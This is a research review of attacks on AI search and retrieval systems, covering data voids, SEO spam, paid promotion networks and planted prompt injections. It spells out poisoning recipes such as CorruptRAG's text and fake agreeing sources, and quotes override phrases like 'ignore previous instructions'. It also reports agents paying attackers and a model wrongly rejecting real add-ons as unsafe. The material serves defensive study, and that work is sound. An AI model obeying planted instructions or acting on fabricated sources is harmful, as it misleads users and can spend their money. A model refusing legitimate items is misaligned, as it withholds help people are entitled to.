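The test's design accounts for part of the 16%. Every page started in the top ten, so a rewrite could push pages out but not bring any in. Even small, pointless changes would push some pages out, and 5.8% of the pages in the experiments fell only from tenth place to eleventh. Rewriting lowered the share of pages among the first 20 candidates by 9% with keyword search but by only 2% with embedding search, so the losses might be smaller in a product that searches mainly by meaning.

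The experiment also shows how much a reranker can change which pages get the places. Of the pages picked from the final ten, 58% had been among the first 20 candidates in the keyword search, and the reranker had moved the other 42% up from lower positions. A hostile page that does well in the first search, as in Chang and colleagues' tests, could lose its place at this step. *SAGEO Arena* did not test this, because its rewritten pages were not hostile.

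Tests that skip the search can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In one of the email tests by Chang and colleagues, an attacker tried to get an agent to run code. On GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the plain instructions worked in 4% of cases when placed directly in the context. The version optimised for retrieval worked in 26%, even though it had to be retrieved first. The test covered only ten questions, but it suggests that the text that gets an attack retrieved can also affect how the model responds to the attack.

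### Questions that few good pages answer

On some subjects there is hardly any competition. Researchers call these data voids: searches for which little or no content exists. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, describe five ways in which they arise, following earlier work on ordinary search engines:

- News breaks, and people search for it before reliable reports exist.
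- Someone coins a new term and writes the only pages that use it.
- Writers abandon an old term that other people still search for.
- Two wordings for the same thing lead to separate sets of pages.
- A question is so loaded or conspiratorial that serious sources never address it.

Guerra and colleagues created 56 such voids with harmless invented claims. One claim was that all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red. They published a single web page for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The rate was slightly lower for sceptical questions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

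Some voids were easier to fill than others. Pages tied to breaking news did best. Pages that used a new name for a familiar thing, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, did somewhat worse than average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that they lost out to existing pages about the familiar thing, as expected from the competition level, but this difference too could be due to chance.

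One of the invented claims was about the Epstein files, a heavily covered news subject, and its page appeared in only one of nine answers. A single case is weak evidence, and Guerra and colleagues say that a fair comparison between data voids and well-covered subjects would need a separate experiment, because results varied so much even among the voids.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, come closer to such a comparison. They wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a widely discussed technology question, and published an article on each subject on nine websites that AI search tools often cite. For a week they put questions about the three subjects to ten tools, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services. The articles contained invented details, so the researchers could tell when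 an answer used an article even if it didn't link to it.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing one, from the first citation on | Answers repeating an invented detail, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns include only the tools that cited an article at all, so they overstate how often a typical user would have seen one. Across all tools, subjects and days, 17.5% of answers cited an article.

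The opinion result fits the idea of competition well, since the new articles had to outrank everything people had already written on the question. The product result is harder to explain, because no page had mentioned the product before either. The likely reason is that the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, and such questions also bring up pages about real products, which compete with the new articles. Liu and colleagues caution that the subject, the amount of existing material and the kind of question all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

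They also tried ten other made-up subjects, including products, places and foods, with one post on each of three websites. For nine of the ten, at least one tool cited a post or included an invented detail in its answers, and for six of the ten, no more than five tools cited a post. So the weak result for the first product doesn't hold for invented subjects in general. But none of the ten had much existing coverage, so these tests don't show how the same posts would do against strong competition.

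### Where a page is published

Whether a page appeared in an answer depended on the site that hosted it as well as on the page's words. Guerra and colleagues put some of their pages on a website more than six years old, and these appeared in 56% of the answers about them. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they left for search engines to find on their own appeared in none, even though there were almost no competing pages. The researchers could not track whether crawlers had visited those sites, but the simplest explanation is that the pages never entered an index.

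Liu and colleagues found a similar effect. They wrote five pairs of closely matched articles about little-known places and published one of each pair on a website that AI search tools cited often and the other on a site that the tools cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

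An often-cited site can still be easy to publish on. On average, 8.2 of the ten domains that each tool cited most accepted material from ordinary users. In one test, Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to publicise a made-up research topic. The service published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment, and Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, cited one of them an hour after the last was published. Preferring certain sites therefore keeps out an unknown blog but is much less effective against someone who posts on the preferred sites.

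Posting more articles also brought diminishing returns. On one popular site, a single article drew 24 citations and twenty articles drew 128, about five times as many. The test used a different made-up subject for each number of articles, so differences between the subjects may explain some of this. Competition for places would still produce roughly this pattern, because articles on the same subject also compete with one another.

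After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted the articles used in their main experiment. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the made-up concept on each of the four remaining days of the test. The tools were probably working from stored copies, so a page can keep its place in the answers for some time after it is removed from the web.

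## How much manipulated content do AI search engines already keep out?

AI search products keep out nearly all traditional search spam, but they are worse at keeping out promotional articles that people write for AI search and publish on well-known sites. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on spam, from a test of sites that had already fooled Google.

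### A thousand spam sites

Black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO) means pushing a site up the search results with tricks that break the search engine's rules. To find sites that did this, Chen and colleagues searched Google for 11,800 terms, some of them popular and others connected with illegal goods or services, and saved the top 50 results for each. They selected 1,000 sites, each paired with the search term that had found it, including 200 for each of these tricks:

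- Semantic confusion: a page mixes illegal promotions into copied legitimate text.
- Redirection: a page on a trusted site forwards visitors to the promoted one.
- Cloaking: a site shows one page to search crawlers and another to people.
- Keyword stuffing: a page crams in popular search terms unrelated to its content.
- Link farms: many low-quality sites link to one another to look important.

The researchers entered each search term three times into nine AI search products and recorded where the site dropped out. A site dropped out at the understanding stage if the product answered without searching, at retrieval if the product searched but didn't find it, and at summarising if the product found it but left it out of the answer's references. On average, understanding blocked 15.7% of the sites that reached it, retrieval blocked 98.2% and summarising blocked 85.2%.

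Each rate applies only to what the earlier stages let through. Of 1,000 sites, 157 drop out because the product doesn't search, which leaves 843. Retrieval blocks 98.2% of those, leaving about 15, and summarising removes all but about two. The overall blocking rate is therefore

$$1-(1-0.157)(1-0.982)(1-0.852)\approx 0.9978$$

or 99.78%. The table shows the rates for each product. The last column multiplies them out.

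| Product | Did not search | Blocked at retrieval | Blocked at summarising | Sites cited, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | not observable | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini | 16.3% | not observable | 99.8% | about 2 |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% | about 6 |
| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% | about 16 |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 1 |
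| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | none left | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 0 |

Semantic confusion worked best. Komo cited about 9 of the 200 sites that used it. No keyword-stuffed site made it into any product's references.

### How far to trust the 99.78%

ChatGPT did not search for three-quarters of the terms. In about 30% of those cases it refused for safety reasons, and in the rest it misread the term, for example as a statement rather than a search. Counting this as a defence is generous, because an answer without a search leaves out good pages as well as spam. The researchers also couldn't see which pages ChatGPT and Gemini retrieved. The 98.2% average for retrieval requires counting both as 100%, and the other seven products average 97.7%.

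Neither problem changes the total much. Ignoring the understanding stage altogether and using 97.7% for retrieval still gives 99.66%.

The choice of sites matters more. A site counted as a success on Google if it appeared anywhere in the top 50, but an AI product typically reads only about ten results. A site in 40th place would therefore not have reached the model even if the product had used Google's ranking unchanged. If the 1,000 sites had been spread evenly over the 50 places, cutting the list to ten would have removed 80% of them, even if the product could not recognise spam.

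The products may also have let in spam beyond the 1,000 test sites. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to check all the references the products returned for illegal search terms. Across the seven products with observable retrieval, the share of illicit sites ranged from 0.7% for Perplexity to 11% for Open WebUI. ChatGPT cited none of the test sites, but 2% of its references were illicit. The classifier makes mistakes, and people searching for illegal goods sometimes want illicit sites. Even so, these figures suggest that the products block illicit sites less reliably than they blocked the 1,000 test sites.

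The 99.78% figure also covers only pages that the final answer cites, and a model can use a page without citing it. If every retrieved page had entered the context, exposure would have averaged about 2% across the seven products and reached about 5% for Komo.

The models were already old. ChatGPT and all five open-source products used GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini used Gemini 1.5. Newer models may refuse, search and cite differently. The retrieval result should depend less on the model, because the product's search engine does most of the retrieval.

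### Query rewriting as an accidental defence

Most of the products Chen and colleagues examined reword the user's query to get better results, which also disrupts spam. When the researchers entered the reworded queries into Google, about 98% no longer returned the spam site. Even among queries that differed from the original by less than a tenth, measured by character edits, fewer than 10% returned it. Many spam sites target one exact phrase, so a small change can be enough to miss them. Some of the loss may have had other causes, since search results change and spam sites disappear.

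Newer versions of ChatGPT reword queries even more consistently. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded ChatGPT's searches for 80 questions between March and July 2026. They ran every question 20 times each on two of these versions, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. In the 2,939 runs where they could see the queries, neither version searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, about two-thirds of the runs searched only in English, so a spam site built around a Chinese phrase would rarely have matched.

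The results also varied from run to run. More than 40% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of its 20 runs, so a hostile page that appears once may not appear the next time someone asks.

Rewording is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who expects it. Chang and colleagues' optimised texts mostly survived it, and an attacker can guess the likely rewordings and put them on the page. In Jiang and colleagues' results, repeated searches often found different pages on the same websites, so someone who can publish several articles on one of those sites depends less on any single wording.

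### A preference for well-known sites

Chen and colleagues also compared the popularity of the websites that Google and the AI products returned for trending searches. Most of the AI products favoured popular sites more than Google did. ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference makes it harder for spam on an unknown domain to appear among the links.

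Khoj and Perplexica were exceptions, because they made up web addresses and more than 60% of their links were unreliable as a result. Their near-perfect blocking rates are therefore less impressive, since a product that makes up most of its links is unlikely to return any particular site, including a hostile one.

### Pages written for AI search

The 1,000 spam sites used tricks aimed at ordinary search engines. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 blog sites promoting different brands of the same type of product. They divided them into nine groups of 50. One group had plain pages, and another used semantic confusion. Each of the other seven used a strategy aimed at AI search:

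- adding guesses at how the product would reword the query
- breaking the text into shorter paragraphs
- linking the 50 sites to one another
- doubling the number of images
- adding another level of subheadings
- cutting irrelevant text and saying more about the product
- putting a question before each paragraph

The researchers asked each AI product for recommendations ten times and counted how often each group's sites appeared. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites, which left seven products. The table shows what share of all retrieved test sites came from each of four groups. If the strategies made no difference, every group's share would be about 11%.

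| Product | Plain pages | Semantic confusion | Guessed queries | Shorter paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3% | 0% | 19.8% | 28.1% |
| Komo | 8.3% | 0% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| Open WebUI | 9.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Khoj | 12.4% | 3.5% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Storm | 13.9% | 1.4% | 23.7% | 9.5% |
| Perplexica | 20.3% | 0% | 7.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 0% | 21.7% | 65.2% |

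Semantic confusion, the most effective of the old tricks, did worse than plain pages on almost every product. Guessed queries and shorter paragraphs each beat plain pages on six of the seven products. Some of these shares come from small counts, especially for the sites that made it into final answers. Perplexity's shares at that stage are all multiples of 12.5%, so it may have cited test sites as few as eight times.

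The experiment compares the strategies, but it can't show how often such pages would appear in ordinary answers. For ethical reasons, the researchers prompted each product to search only within a domain they owned, so the test sites didn't compete with established ones.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the model succeeds where black-hat SEO fails. The results don't fully support this claim, because the 1,000 spam sites had to compete with the whole web, unlike the 450 test sites. The paper's own experiments have a similar limit. Seven methods of rewriting a page succeeded about 50% of the time on average, but every page was already among the candidates.

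### Why tests of embedding search find a weaker barrier

Retrieval let through only about 2% of the spam sites, whereas Chang and colleagues got their optimised documents into the top five results for 94% of questions. Much of the difference comes from the attacker's effort. The spammers had built their sites for Google, while Chang and colleagues tailored each text to one question and to the embedding model the search used. Their untailored instructions did no better than the spam.

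The searches also differed. Chang and colleagues' documents were already in the collection, so only their wording affected whether the search found them. A spam site first has to get into the index of whichever search engine the AI product uses, where an unknown domain can count against it. Rewording the question also hurts a site that depends on an exact phrase more than it hurts a text that matches the question's meaning.

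Both results can therefore be right. A company that searches its own files by embedding alone is closer to Chang and colleagues' set-up, and a public AI search engine is closer to Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Neither study tested what marketing companies now sell as a service, which is writing pages for AI search and publishing them on a well-known site, where they compete with the rest of the web.

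### A paid promotion network

For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a made-up company from a Chinese marketing vendor. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for the names of other clients and the accounts that promoted those clients. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese content platforms and identified 466,357 articles as probable paid promotion. The median account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers, so the articles there could hardly have relied on regular readers.

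In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin, for recommendations in nine product categories that the network promotes. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2% with likely copies on other sites, and to 20% with every page that named the client. The 20% figure overestimates paid promotion because it includes independent coverage.

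Results differed widely between assistants. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages that Wenxin cited but none of those that ChatGPT cited. Wenxin relied heavily on Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Of the accounts that promoted the clients, 21% of those on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 1% of those on Bilibili.

Tang and colleagues point out that an article on such a platform benefits from the platform's reputation even though no editor has reviewed it. The preference for well-known sites can therefore help a promoter as well as keep out spam. The problem extends beyond shopping. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research in which about 30% of citations in answers to political queries led to user-generated content.

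It is harder to tell whether the articles changed the recommendations. In answers to 14 further questions, eight assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for smaller brands, but some of them also had independent coverage, and clients with more articles were not named more often. In the earlier set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. The articles' influence could explain this difference, but a well-known brand would also appear more often in both pages and answers.

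Two assistants treated the same claim from a bicycle brand's campaign differently. The network's articles called the brand the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this in two of three runs, while Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

The questions all came from categories that the network targets, so its share of citations across all questions is probably much lower. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise pages optimised for AI search and ran it on a broader sample of 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini's search had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.1% of the pages from Google and 9.1% of those from Gemini, so Gemini's search showed no sign of filtering out more optimised pages than Google Search did.

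The true shares may be much lower. Judging by its test scores, the detector wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary pages, so about half of the flagged pages would be false alarms. An optimised page can also be accurate and useful. The flagged share was higher for recent pages, at 7% of those last modified in 2024 and 16% of those last modified in 2026. The detector is more likely to flag ordinary text if an AI wrote it, which could explain some of the increase.

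### Planted instructions on the open web

Pages with planted instructions for AI models are much rarer than promotional articles. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. If each search returned ten random pages, about one search in 12,400 would include such a page.

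Most of the instructions had nothing to do with changing search answers. The table covers 15,387 instances from the crawl and two services that scan internet servers. An instance can have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | do not train on this page |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | include a certain word in the reply |
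| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | ignore earlier instructions |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal data | 13 | reveal the system's instructions |

Many of the planted instructions would never reach a model through an ordinary search. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and a system that keeps only the page's text would discard them. The instructions were also less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which AI search tends to prefer. But they tend to last. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions at that time.

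Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers.

These counts miss instructions in other wordings or languages, and pages that show the instruction only to AI agents. The crawl also leaves out most social media. The number of attacks may be growing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were unsophisticated, and many looked like pranks or experiments.

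An average over the whole web is also a poor guide to the risk for a question that an attacker has chosen. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns, discovered by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first used SEO to push their sites up the search results. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler sent its own agent to the site using 26 different models, the agent paid with four of the models.

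The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted source to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none of them made this mistake.

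## Is a model safer reading few results or many?

A model that reads more search results is more likely to read at least one hostile page, but less likely to read mostly hostile ones. Which effect matters more depends on how many hostile pages an attack needs to succeed and on whether the system checks its sources against one another.

### Two opposite effects

Suppose each place in the context has a 2% chance of holding a hostile page, whatever the other places hold. For $k$ places, the chances of at least one hostile page and of a hostile majority are

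$$P(\text{at least one})=1-0.98^{k}\qquad P(\text{majority})=\sum_{i>k/2}\binom{k}{i}\,0.02^{i}\,0.98^{k-i}$$

| Places | At least one hostile page | Hostile majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| 20 | 33% | about 3 in 100 trillion |
| 100 | 87% | practically zero |

If one hostile page can change the answer, reading 100 results is about nine times as risky as reading five. If the attack needs a majority of the results, its chance of success is only about 1 in 13,000 with five results and almost zero with 20.

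Real attackers, however, choose a question and write several pages for it, so a question with one hostile result is more likely to have a second than if the pages were scattered at random. In the extreme case, an attacker picks 2% of questions and fills every place in their results. The average share of hostile pages is still 2%, but the chance of a hostile majority is also 2%, about 260 times higher than with five independent places. Reading more results doesn't reduce that chance as long as the attacker can fill the extra places.

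Most attackers have a limited number of pages, so reading more results can dilute a small coordinated attack. Five hostile pages at the top of the ranking fill a five-place context but only a quarter of a 20-place one. However, the extra places are easier to get into, because the score needed falls with each one. In the earlier lawn example, a hostile page scoring 0.72 would miss the top five but make the top six. Lower places may therefore be more likely than upper ones to contain a hostile page.

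### How many hostile texts an attack needs

Zou and colleagues' attack had a 97% success rate on Natural Questions in a test where the system read only five results per question. They planted five hostile texts for each question, and these took 96% of the places.

The researchers also varied the number of hostile texts among the five results. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

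| Hostile texts out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

More hostile texts did more harm, but the harm didn't jump at three, where they became the majority. A single hostile text already succeeded about half the time. If each result independently had a 2% chance of being hostile, then at the Natural Questions success rates, about 4.7% of all questions would get a wrong answer, and 94% of those errors would come from contexts with just one hostile text. This estimate somewhat overstates the risk, since unconnected attackers would rarely push the same false answer.

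Zou and colleagues also found that having the system read more results weakened the attack considerably but didn't stop it. With PaLM 2, a model from 2023, the attack succeeded on 99% of HotpotQA questions when the system read five results, and on 41% when it read 50, at most five of them hostile.

Later attacks were designed to work with a single text. One is CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated sources, and presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text as ordinary prose.

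With one such text per question and five results to read, four GPT models gave the false answer 84% to 98% of the time. The basic version of the older attack succeeded 52% to 83% of the time when Zhang and colleagues limited it to one text as well. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system read 30 results instead of five.

In another test, the researchers added texts supporting the correct answer. On Natural Questions, this cut the older attack's success rate from 69% to 14%, but the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. The difference is probably due to CorruptRAG's wording, which presents the correct answer as one that many outdated sources give. The models seem to have treated the added texts as more of those outdated sources and given them less weight.

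*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a longer story. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the correct answer is Greg Wise. The hostile text mentions that earlier cast lists named Wise, then cites fictitious, newly catalogued studio contracts as a correction and lists film archives that supposedly now credit Hugh Grant. One hostile text per question produced the false answer 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the collection, compared with 28% to 77% for CorruptRAG in the same tests.

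In these tests, clean passages had little chance of outnumbering the hostile one. The Natural Questions collection held at most 127 clean passages for 100 questions, and the HotpotQA collection held two per question. The four models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run.

The MS MARCO results are more informative about retrieval. The collection held 9,139 clean passages, and a hostile text reached the top five for only 66% of questions. The attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions, so it must have worked more than 90% of the time when the model read a hostile text. Far more attacks failed because the hostile text missed the top five than because the model resisted it.

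### Whether search agents endorse manipulated pages

Newer models differ widely in how they handle such pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. This was a different team from the one that tested the 1,000 spam sites. The models could run any number of searches, each returning up to ten real Google results. The researchers replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer recommended it.

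None of the 264 attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.8% worked on GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 31.4%, and the average was 13.4%. Newer models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed, but the comparison between types of attack is still useful.

| Manipulation | Results replaced | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
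| False facts hidden in the page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Promotional search snippet above a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Page from an invented institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Invented institution, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions, which need to appear in only one search result, hardly ever worked. Making several pages appear to agree worked much better, even though seven of the first ten results were genuine.

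In Chen and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3 Flash, an attacker gained more from adding a second apparent source than from repeating a page or changing its position. One promotional page succeeded 39% of the time, two from different apparent sources 55%, and three 77%. Repeating a page from the same invented institution made little difference, and neither did placing the hostile pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list.

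Each search returned at most ten results, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading 20 would have helped. It might not have, because genuine pages about other products don't necessarily contradict a page that promotes an unfamiliar one. Adding more genuine pages may therefore give the model no reason to reject the promotional page.

The models that best resisted the planted pages seemed to do so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged those pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied more on what it had learned in training.

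That approach failed when the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Given three agreeing pages about an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten cases. Claude never did, but even with unaltered search results it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, so a model with a low attack rate can also reject real things.

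### Answering from separate groups of passages

Some defences compare sources with one another, unlike filters that judge each page on its own. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called RobustRAG. It divides the search results into groups, has the model answer the question separately from each group, and combines the answers.

In the RobustRAG paper's example, a search returns six passages, one of them hostile. An ordinary system puts all six into one context, where the hostile passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG splits them into three groups of two and answers from each group separately, so the hostile passage can affect only one of the three answers.

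Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords and counts each at most once per answer, so a hostile passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to that word's count. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token. Because no probability can exceed 1, each group has a limited effect on the result.

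These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack but had no such guarantee. The researchers mostly considered one hostile passage among ten. In actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attackers' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

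Reading passages in larger groups lets the model combine facts from them, but it also lets one hostile passage spoil a larger share of the votes. If the model reads ten passages in pairs, two hostile passages can spoil two of the five answers, compared with two of ten if it reads each passage alone. However, passages read alone may not answer a question that needs several facts, such as the earlier one about summer temperatures in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics.

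### Keeping the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also have the model answer from each document separately, but use those answers only to decide which documents to keep. The steps are:

1. The model answers the question once from each document. The system drops documents for which the answer is "I don't know".
2. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the system links the two documents.
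3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The main model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

The researchers illustrate this with five documents, two of them hostile. If the documents are numbered by rank and the hostile ones are 4 and 5, document 4 might contradict 1, 2 and 3, while document 5 contradicts only 3, perhaps because the comparison missed its conflicts with the others. The largest consistent sets are then documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. These can't be merged into a set of four, because 3 and 5 contradict each other.

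Both sets have three documents, so the system uses the ranking to break the tie. Document 3 ranks above document 5, so the system keeps 1, 2 and 3, which are all honest. Without the tie-break, it could have kept a hostile document. If documents 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the same rule would have led it to keep the hostile one. Preferring high ranks therefore helps only as far as the search engine keeps hostile pages out of the top places.

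The table shows how GPT-4o-mini performed with ten search results. In each attack, the researchers replaced one document with a planted instruction. The first two rows of each group show the percentage of correct answers, and the biographies are scored for quality out of 100.

| System and test | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, RealtimeQA | 77 | 49 | 64 |
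| Ordinary, Natural Questions | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41 |
| Ordinary, biographies | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, RealtimeQA | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RobustRAG, Natural Questions | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| RobustRAG, biographies | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG, RealtimeQA | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| ReliabilityRAG, Natural Questions | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG, biographies | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack and prevented most of the damage when there was one. RobustRAG was about as robust under attack but produced worse biographies, probably because a list of keywords loses too much of the content. Results for planted false statements were similar. A current model that already follows few planted instructions would gain less from either defence.

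### What the guarantee requires

ReliabilityRAG removes every hostile document when fewer than half are hostile, provided that honest answers never contradict one another and the system detects every contradiction between an honest answer and a hostile one. Under these assumptions, the honest documents form a consistent set that contains more than half of the total. Any consistent set with a hostile document can't contain an honest one, so it must be smaller.

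Shen and colleagues also prove a result for imperfect detection. Let $m$ be the number of honest documents, $\epsilon_1$ the highest chance of reporting a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the highest chance of missing one between an honest answer and a hostile one. The theorem requires that at most one fifth of the documents are hostile and that

$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

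for small constants $\mu$ between 0 and ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where $e\approx 2.718$. For large enough collections of results, the chance of keeping a hostile document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With 20 documents, four of them hostile, $\mu=0.25$ and $\delta=0.1$, the system can miss up to 23% of contradictions with hostile answers, but it must report false contradictions between honest ones less than 1.6% of the time. The second limit gets stricter as the number of honest documents rises. The comparison model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one, but these scores don't establish that its false alarms are this rare.

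Simulations with less demanding error rates better show what happens with few documents. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20% or 40% of contradictions missed, the largest consistent sets almost never included a hostile document until about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20, were hostile.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that errors for different pairs are independent. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for places in the search results. If an attacker finds a wording that hides the contradiction with one honest answer, that wording will probably hide the contradiction with similar answers too. The true risk could then be much higher than the simulated risk.

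### What the extra checking costs

For ten results, ReliabilityRAG calls the main model up to 11 times instead of once, with ten calls for separate answers and one for the final answer. The smaller model compares up to 45 pairs of answers. With 20 results, these maximums rise to 21 calls and 190 pairs.

An ordinary computer can find the largest consistent set among twenty documents in milliseconds by checking all of the roughly one million possible subsets. Each additional document doubles the number of subsets, so this method becomes impractical for hundreds of documents.

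Most of the extra cost comes from reading documents twice, once separately and once in the final set. In the earlier price example, ten pages of 4,096 tokens each cost about 8 cents to read, so the total could approach 16 cents. The model can generate the separate answers at the same time, but it can't start the final answer until those answers and the comparisons are finished.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues use random samples. In their test with 50 documents, the system drew two documents at a time, answered from them, and repeated this 20 times. It then looked for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. It had to read at most 40 documents, while an ordinary system reads all 50.

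Higher-ranked documents were more likely to be selected. With the weights used in the test, the first document had about a 10% chance on each draw and the fiftieth about 0.06%. If hostile documents have 10% of the total weight, the chance that a pair contains none is $0.9^2=0.81$. The chance that at least half of the 20 samples contain a hostile document is then at most about 2%.

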